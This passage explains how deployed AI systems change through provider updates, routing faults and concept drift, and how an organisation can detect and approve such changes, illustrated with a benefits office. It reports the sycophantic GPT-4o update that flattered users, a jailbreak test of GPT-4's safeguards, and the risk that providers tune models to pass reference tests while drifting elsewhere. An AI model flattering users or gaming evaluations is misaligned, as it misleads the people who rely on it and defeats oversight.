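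The grid operator can create its own difficult cases in a simulator. Butler and Finelli found that this could let testers measure even very high reliability if the system receives few requests in real use and can be run quickly in tests. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that handled one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with more than a million years for one that handled ten inputs a second.

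Butler and Finelli doubted that many real systems would benefit. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it. The grid operator also has to assume that its simulator produces faults as varied as those on the real network, in realistic proportions.

### Separate protection

The office could add another safeguard so that it doesn't have to prove the AI system is extremely reliable. Suppose a simple rule makes an emergency payment whenever a claim has waited 14 days, whichever pile it is in. A family would then go without income for weeks only if the system misplaced the claim and the rule also failed. If the rule fails at most 1 time in 20, the system can misplace 1 claim in 500 and the office will still meet the target of 1 in 10,000. To show this, the office would need about 60 tests of the rule and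 1,500 claims handled by the system, all without a failure, though it would have somewhat less than 95% confidence in the combined result.

Britain's nuclear industry already followed this logic when Littlewood and Strigini wrote. Its guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

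Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the rule works as well on the claims the system gets wrong as on the rest. This is reasonable for a rule that looks only at a date, since a confusing letter doesn't affect its result. But both safeguards would fail if a claim never entered the database.

The assumption that failures are independent is much less safe if the second safeguard is another language model. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

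Ordinary testing can easily miss a tendency for versions to fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions fails about once in 10,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who concluded that the versions failed independently would estimate the joint failure rate at about 3 in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low. An office that uses a second model to check the first therefore has to measure how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. The better the first model is, the longer it will take to collect enough errors.

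## How an AI system changes after it is deployed

The benefits office needs 30 weeks of clean checks on one unchanged system, but it doesn't control most of that system. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model would keep updating itself during use. When the weights are fixed, a lasting change in how claims are sorted usually means that someone has altered the system, or that the claims or the benefit rules have changed.

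### The layers that can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes between changes to the model, the system around it and the products people use to reach it.

A provider can change the model itself by training it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each combining many small adjustments. A provider can also compress the weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that developers evaluate the full-precision model and rarely recheck the compressed one. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting services and found that only Together AI published the precision at which it ran each model.

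Instructions are much easier to change than weights, and a small edit can make a system perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding product on 16 April 2026. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no decline. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

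Filters can differ between sellers of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not have them. A claimant's account of domestic violence might therefore trigger a filter on Azure but not on OpenAI's service.

Retrieval and tools bring in outside material that changes by itself. In October 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek let customers' software use its search engine (*Change Log*, 2026). If the benefits office connected its system to a search engine like this, the answers could change whenever web pages did. The office could also change the answers by adding new guidance to the documents its system looks up. Routing is harder to observe, because none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses in its responses which route a request took.

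A provider can also change its chatbot separately from its application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. In 2023 Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI said that models in the API did not change without notice. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this statement did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected changed more often. When DeepSeek updated its V4-Flash model in July 2026, it changed the API but not its app or website. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. A caseworker who tests a difficult claim in the chatbot may therefore be using a different system from the one that sorts claims through the API.

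### One name for eleven models

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version, so a customer's software keeps working without edits when the model changes.

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat shows how often this can happen. Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek pointed it to eleven models in turn, from V2-0517 to V4-Flash. The gaps between changes ranged from one week to about 21 weeks. If the benefits office had started its 30-week test on deepseek-chat at any time in those two years, the model would have changed before the test ended.

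In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue the name that July, and told customers to request deepseek-v4-flash or deepseek-v4-pro instead. The model behind deepseek-v4-flash still changed, even though the name looks like a fixed version. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the model with a retrained one, and in September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests under that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

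DeepSeek published the dates of these updates and the new models' names, so they were not silent updates, which are changes in behaviour that a provider does not disclose and tie to a named version and date. But its entries usually list gains on benchmarks, and none lists a fall in a score, so they would do little to help an office find out whether the new model was worse at reading letters from self-employed people.

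Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's model identifiers have not included a date. A buyer could mistake such a name for an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall report that each one refers to a fixed snapshot. Buyers have to read the provider's documentation to find out which kind of name they are using. Five of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample document a name that customers can use to stay on one snapshot, and two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

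Choosing a snapshot keeps the model fixed until the provider retires it. The filters, routing and hosting can still change.

### When the claims or the rules change

The system can also get worse without anyone touching it. Suppose x is a claim, y is the pile where it belongs, and P_t(x, y) is the mix of claims and right answers at time t. *RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, writes g_t(x) for the outcome that version t of a system chooses for a request. The office's error rate is then the chance that the system's choice differs from the right one:

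E_t = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P_t

The mix can be split into two parts, P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x), so the error rate can change for three reasons.

| What changes | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system | g_{t+1}(x) ≠ g_t(x) for some claims | The provider points an alias to a new model |
| The inputs | P_{t+1}(x) ≠ P_t(x) | A recession brings more claims from self-employed people |
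| The relation between inputs and right answers | P_{t+1}(y \| x) ≠ P_t(y \| x) | A new law raises the savings limit |

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs concept drift. Concept drift can be abrupt. If a system sorts 2% of claims wrongly and a new savings limit changes the correct category for 3% of claims, the error rate could jump to 5% overnight, even though the system and the kinds of claims people send in are the same.

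An office that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has this problem too. It may even have to change the system on purpose, because a model that learned the old savings limit will tend to keep applying it until someone gives it the new one.

### What outsiders can find out

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much providers disclose about changes after release. The main scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and whether safety evaluations identify the version tested. They used it to score nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21), and used a shorter set of questions for the seven hosting services.

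One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Two companies could earn only 35 points because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to them. Averaging each company's percentage instead gives 45.0%. The scores cover only what companies publish, so a low score doesn't mean that a company changes its models more often or more carelessly.

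Eight of the nine companies keep a change log, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of individual models as well as new releases. Two flag changes that affect safety. Seven publish safety figures, but outsiders could not match any company's published evaluation to the system it serves. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives test results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results.

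Anthropic came closest, because it names the snapshot it tested. But customers still have to trust that the same weights, instructions and filters are used to answer their requests. Requiring proof is a demanding standard, and buyers take a supplier's word about many things, but part of the standard is clearly achievable. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm later that the deployment is identical. Outsiders who want to run their own tests face another obstacle, because six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

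*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached the same conclusion about 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met its test for linking a published evaluation to the system being served. The paper's question and test are so similar to Abraham and Bucknall's that the two papers may come from the same project, so this one shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

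It does add experiments, including one in which the researchers probed systems over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Others compared services running DeepSeek V3, and languages within one deployment. Behaviour could vary with time, service and language. The researchers could not tell what caused the differences, because no public record tied the served system to a particular version.

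An AI system's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. When asked whether a number was prime and told to think step by step, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June. GPT-3.5, the older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period. Changes like these need to be interpreted with care.

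AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that many readers had confused behaviour with capability. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. Providers regularly retrain a model's behaviour, at little cost compared with the original training, and this can hide an ability without removing it.

The newsletter also found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. When the newsletter tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. It concluded that neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and that only the usual guess had changed.

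The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites, so accuracy still fell after the correction. But many of the added composites have small factors such as 2 or 5, while the newsletter had excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so its accuracy on the evenly split set was barely better than chance.

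The programming results support the newsletter's objection more clearly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June version's answers passed, compared with 52% for the March version.

A change in behaviour can harm the benefits office as much as a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. The share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June version kept capitalising the first letter. If the office's software looked for "[urgent]", it would miss every "[Urgent]", even when the model had classified the claim correctly.

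Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays fairly steady. GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou cautioned that it is very hard to say in general whether such models are improving or declining.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

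Chen and colleagues compared snapshots that customers could choose between, but ChatGPT's users had no such choice when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new version on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

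OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had done harm in combination. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the version because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision. A public body that judged a chatbot for claimants by satisfaction ratings could make the same mistake, since people may well like a chatbot that agrees they are entitled to a payment.

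By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

### Faulty servers

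Customers can also get worse answers from a model whose weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the computers and software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

On 5 August Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, ones set up for much longer texts. If the benefits office had been using the model directly from Anthropic, about eight of its 1,000 claims a week would have been affected. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some customers were affected more than others because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too.

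A configuration error on 25 August made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in code. Around the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the next word and removed an old workaround it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. Without the workaround, the system sometimes excluded the most likely next word.

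The effects depended on where a customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The stray characters appeared on neither service. Staying on one snapshot would not have protected any customer, because the faults were outside the model.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's page of incident notices, the company announced on 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing fault began, that it had found the root causes. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems.

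In spring 2026 Anthropic's tests again failed to catch a decline, this time in Claude Code. The limit on answer length was one of three causes. The second was a change in March that lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Anthropic told users about it in the product and reversed it on 7 April after they complained. The third was a bug in a feature that deleted old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. The bug made the deletion continue with every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

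Users helped to find the problem. InfoQ (2026) reported that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. The API was unaffected, so an office in this position might have seen its programmers struggle with Claude Code while its claims system, which ran on the same model through the API, worked normally.

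### Why providers keep updating

Many updates fix problems that customers want solved. In September 2025, DeepSeek released an update to stop its model from mixing Chinese and English. Other updates reduced made-up facts or made answers shorter and cheaper.

An organisation that stayed on the March version of GPT-4 to avoid formatting problems would also have kept weaker safeguards than the June version had. Chen and colleagues wrapped 100 sensitive questions in a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The March version directly answered 78% of them and the June version 31%.

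Some of these repairs have to be quick. If OpenAI had been required to give customers a month's notice of every change, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have stayed in use for another month. A provider may also have good reason not to tell customers about a security flaw until it has fixed it, since the details could help attackers. Once the flaw is fixed, the provider can publish the date of the repair and the affected versions.

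An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to learn about security flaws and install the repairs itself.

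## Detecting a change and approving the system again

An organisation that can't stop its system from changing can still try to detect each change and decide whether to keep relying on the system. For the benefits office, this means recording what it runs, rerunning a fixed set of old claims after each change, checking a sample of new claims, and comparing the results with those of the earlier version. If the results differ enough to cause concern, someone has to decide whether to approve the changed system, restrict what it does or go back to the old one.

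### Records and a regression set

The record should cover the whole system as it runs, including the model name the office requested, the version the provider reported in its reply, the instructions, the filter settings, the documents the system looks up and the tools it can use. If errors rise in March and the office has no such record, it will struggle to tell whether the cause was a change made by the provider, a change made by its own staff or a change in the claims.

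A regression set is a fixed collection of test cases that the office runs again after each change. The office could start with the 500 claims from its trial, since caseworkers have already settled which pile each belongs in. It could add any claim that the live system got seriously wrong, and more of the rare claims where a mistake would be dangerous, such as those from households with no other income. It should also save the old version's answers, because it can't rerun a model that the provider has retired.

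A fixed set of test cases slowly becomes less like the system's real work, so *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set as well. The answers in the fixed set can also go out of date. When a new law raises the savings limit, someone has to check the 500 claims and correct the answers it changes, or a system that follows the law will lose marks.

### Claims that move to a different pile

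The simplest comparison counts the claims that the two versions put in different piles. *RADE* defines this share as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is again version t's choice for claim x. The office can calculate D without knowing the right answers, which makes it cheap.

Imagine that the provider releases a new model and the office runs all 500 claims through it, with these results:

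| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 450 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 15 |

The new version got 25 claims wrong that the old version had got right, and 10 right that the old version had got wrong. Of the 15 that both versions got wrong, 5 moved from one wrong pile to another. So 40 claims changed piles and D is 8%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. If the order of the two versions were reversed, D would still be 8%, but accuracy would have risen from 92% to 95%.

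D also reflects only the choice of pile. If the new version still marks a claim for close examination but gives the caseworker a false reason, D doesn't change. D counts a harmless move the same as one that leaves a family without income. It doesn't count errors that both versions share, such as the 10 claims here that stayed in the same wrong pile.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that how much a model's answers change can be a poor guide to whether its quality has changed. They compared compressed versions of open-weight models with the originals on up to 25,282 benchmark questions, and counted how often an answer flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Two compressed versions of one Llama model had almost the same share of flips, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, while the second was 0.79 percentage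 points less accurate. That loss is small, but over that many questions it is far too large to attribute to chance.

Some answers flip even when nothing has changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the scores flipped, and different hardware or serving software raised the rate to as much as 2.8%. The cause is tiny rounding errors that depend on how the computers group their calculations. The office should therefore run its current system twice before any update, to learn how many claims change piles without one.

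### How many labelled claims the office needs

To measure accuracy, the office needs labelled cases, meaning claims for which it knows the right pile. Suppose it wants to detect a fall from 95% to 92%, or 30 more badly sorted claims in every 1,000. If it checks one random sample of claims from the old version and another from the new, the number it needs in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

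p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm, in either direction, to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The office would need to check about 1,060 claims per version, or 2,120 in all, which would take 530 hours at 15 minutes a claim. To detect a fall half as large, it would need about 3,780 claims per version.

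Testing both versions on the same claims can require far fewer claims than testing each on a separate sample, because it removes the noise that arises when one sample happens to contain harder claims. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of the test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the claims that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of these claims is as likely to be a break (only the old version got it right) as a fix (only the new version did).

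In the example, 25 of the 35 flips were breaks. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only 1.7% of the time. If the office had ignored the pairing and compared 475 right answers with 460 as if they came from separate samples, the figure would have been about 5.4%, and the office might have dismissed a real decline as chance.

The number of paired claims needed depends on f, the share that flip. Rearranging Kübler and colleagues' formula gives

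N = (z₁ + z₂)² × f / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 7% flip, as in the example, the office needs about 610 claims, and each needs only one label because the right pile is the same for both versions. With 500 claims, it would have a 72% chance of noticing the fall. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, 12.2% would flip and the office would need about 1,060 claims. That is as many per version as before, but still half the labelling. Kübler and colleagues test only for declines, and doing the same would reduce the 610 claims to about 480.

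Very small test sets can detect only very large changes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical comparison of two methods on 20 cases, in which the new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. That is a gain of 35 percentage points, yet chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing claims that never flip, because they cost money to run and add nothing to the test. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found that 5,604 gave the same score every time. Dropping those nearly halved the benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. This makes sense when testing dozens of variants of one model. The benefits office should be more careful, because a completely new model may fail on claims that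 the old one always found easy. A set of hard claims would also no longer measure everyday accuracy.

### An alarm for live claims

The regression set won't reveal a new kind of claim, and it can miss a fault that starts between tests. So the office also needs to check live claims, drawn at random from every pile. If it checks 200 a week and normally finds 10 errors, it would find 17 or more about once a year by chance, even if the system hadn't changed.

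A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small excesses so that a lasting rise stands out. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the formula as

U_i = max(0, U_{i−1} + X_i − μ₀ − K)

X_i is the number of errors in week i and μ₀ is the normal number. K is an allowance for chance, often half the rise the organisation wants to detect. The total U starts at zero, never falls below zero, and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold H.

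If accuracy falls to 92%, the office should find about 16 errors a week rather than 10, so it sets K at 3. It sets H at 9. Each week it subtracts 13 from the number of errors and adds the result to U. If it finds 15, 14, 17 and 16 errors in the four weeks after an update, U rises to 2, 3, 7 and then 10. The alarm sounds in the fourth week because U has passed H, although none of the four counts would have been alarming alone. With a lower H, the office would catch a decline sooner but have more false alarms.

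The same method can monitor a model for unfairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies it to the gap between demographic groups in how often a model gives them a favourable result. The method adds up any excess over 0.11 (a tolerated gap of 0.1 plus an allowance of 0.01) and raises an alert once the total passes 0.1. The drift was simulated, so the test shows that the calculation works but provides little evidence of how often real systems would trigger an alert.

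An office that monitors many measures will get false alarms from some of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) raises this problem for hospitals. With 40 measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the office would get an average of two false alarms per check even if nothing had changed.

Alarm settings may also need to change when the model changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarms for decline during long conversations. The researchers developed them on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum alarm detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but it also sounded in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where no decline had been scheduled. An office that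 replaces its model should therefore check its alarm too, perhaps by adding known errors to old data and timing how long the alarm takes to sound.

### Late and missing labels

This assumes that caseworkers can tell the right pile within days. Sometimes they can't, because it may take an investigation to show that a claim that looked safe to pay quickly was not. If labels take 12 weeks to arrive, the four-week alarm sounds in week 16. At 1,000 claims a week and three more errors per hundred, the office would have missorted about 480 extra claims by then, compared with 120 if labels had arrived at once.

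Missing labels can mislead the office as well as delay it. People complain when they don't get their money but usually not when they get too much, so an office that relied on appeals for its labels would miss most overpayments.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that when labels arrive late, tracking accuracy is impractical, so organisations monitor the system's inputs or predictions instead. The office could watch the share of claims that come from self-employed people, or the share that the system puts in each pile. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a similar monitoring system that detected changes in the mix of chest X-rays and other medical images.

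These substitutes are quick, but they treat any change in the inputs or predictions as a sign of worse performance. A factory closure would set off the alarm even if the system sorted every new claim correctly. A new savings limit might not set it off, because the claims and the way the system sorts them could stay the same. The office therefore needs staff to follow new laws as well as the monitoring charts.

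### Comparing a served model with a reference

An outside customer can also test, without labels, whether the model itself has changed. The customer compares today's answers with answers from a reference, such as the same service last month or a trusted copy of an open-weight model. The two sets will rarely match word for word, because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the customer tests whether they could plausibly come from the same source.

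In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether two sets of answers come from the same model by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, to measure their similarity. If both sets come from the same model, an answer should resemble those in the other set as much as those in its own. The test adds together the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. It then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, repeating the calculation each time, to find how large a result chance could produce.

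The test detected compression or watermarking (adding a hidden pattern to text) with a median probability of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 served models that differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The services may have changed since, but the method still works on any model a customer can query.

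Newer methods need much less text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some APIs return these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a small benchmark. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

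The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where a customer might expect the most stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details, although one added that it regularly makes changes. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

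*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need probabilities. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's reply. Even with randomness turned off, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and a slight change to the model usually makes it give the same one every time. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found 8 lasting changes. One was confirmed by the public change log of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

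These tests detect that something has changed, but not whether the office's claims system has got worse. A harmless change of hardware might trigger them. The office can best use them as a cheap daily check to decide when to run the regression set.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that a pass does not certify that the seller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the answers collected. Rare faults are especially easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a check that sent 15 prompts would have had about an 11% chance of encountering the error at all. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that better detects a provider swapping in a compressed model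 for only some requests, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the original, which is impossible to get for a closed model.

### Approving, restricting or rolling back

The office should decide what result would be acceptable before it sees any results. Finding no decline isn't enough to approve the new version. If the new version had got 18 claims wrong that the old version got right, and 17 right that the old version got wrong, the test would not have detected a decline, but the new version could still be about 2.5 percentage points worse. If the office can't accept that possibility, it needs to test more claims.

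A test on 500 claims cannot establish that serious errors are rare, since showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 claims with no serious errors. The office can at least keep a short list of claims that every version must sort correctly, such as past claims where an error left a family without money.

If the new version passes, the office can run it alongside the old one for a week without acting on its answers, then switch over and check more live claims than usual for a month. If most of the 25 broken claims came from self-employed people, the office could send those claims to caseworkers and use the new version for the rest. It should first confirm the pattern on fresh claims, because a pattern found by searching through 25 errors may be chance. Rolling back is the simplest choice, but the office can do it only while the provider still offers the old version.

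### Which changes need a new approval?

An office would never finish testing if it repeated its whole trial after every edit to the instructions, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes require retesting.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different duty for the provider. A capability trigger applies when a model's scores move past a set threshold, when it refuses noticeably more or fewer requests on a fixed safety test, or when it gains a dangerous new ability. The provider would have to repeat the full evaluation of the system. A behaviour trigger applies when answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold, for instance because the model no longer follows a required format. The provider would have to update its documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes instructions, filters, routing, tools or another part of the system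 around the model. The provider would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

This would give the office much better warning than it gets now. But Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that providers might tune their models to pass the reference tests while drifting elsewhere. The duties also don't always match the harm to a particular customer. When GPT-4 began capitalising its bracketed answers, only the behaviour trigger would have applied, and the provider could have met its duty by updating a document. An office whose software missed the capitalised answers would have had to stop using the system until someone fixed the software.

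The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification" (Article 43). Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose the assessment covered. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider set out in advance in the assessment and the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

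Using a claims-sorting system to decide who should repay money would clearly change its purpose. A new model behind the same system is harder to judge. The requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, but it is unclear from the definition whether a fall from 95% to 92% affects compliance. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules rarely tie such terms to measurable behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training and wouldn't help in judging a new filter or instruction.

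The Act also places the duty on whoever supplies the whole AI system under their own name, who may be a small software company that rents its model from someone else. That company can't assess a model update it doesn't know about. The office might take on the supplier's duties itself, because Article 25 applies them to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.

### Approving future changes in advance

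The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some changes approved before making them. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI divides a plan into three parts.

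The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For example, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain the model on images from a new type of scanner. The description also covers whether the changes will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same version. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection.

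The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model and measure its performance, and it sets the results the new version must achieve. It also covers how the manufacturer will release the update, tell users about the change and monitor the device afterwards. If a retrained model doesn't achieve the required results, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

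The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the device with and without it, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also covers the combined effects of the changes, since two updates that are safe separately may interact badly.

The benefits office could write a similar plan. The description might allow newer snapshots of the same model for the same three piles. The protocol might require at least 610 paired claims, no errors on the must-pass list and a month of extra checks. Any change that let the system reject a claim would fall outside the plan and need a full new approval.

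The plan works because a device manufacturer controls its own updates. An office that rents a model can copy this only partly, by staying on one snapshot and choosing when to switch to another. It can't describe in advance a change to filters or servers that the provider hasn't announced, so its plan can only cover what the office will do once it notices such a change.

### Repairs that can't wait

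Repeated approval can delay urgent repairs, as can a compulsory notice period. If an office spends six weeks testing the fix for a flaw that reveals claimants' details, those details remain exposed during that time. A strict reapproval rule might also discourage providers from making small improvements.

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD.AI website, proposes matching the checks to the type of update. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or extend it to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would require a simpler assessment or none. Regulators would encourage updates that improve safety. The post gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's.

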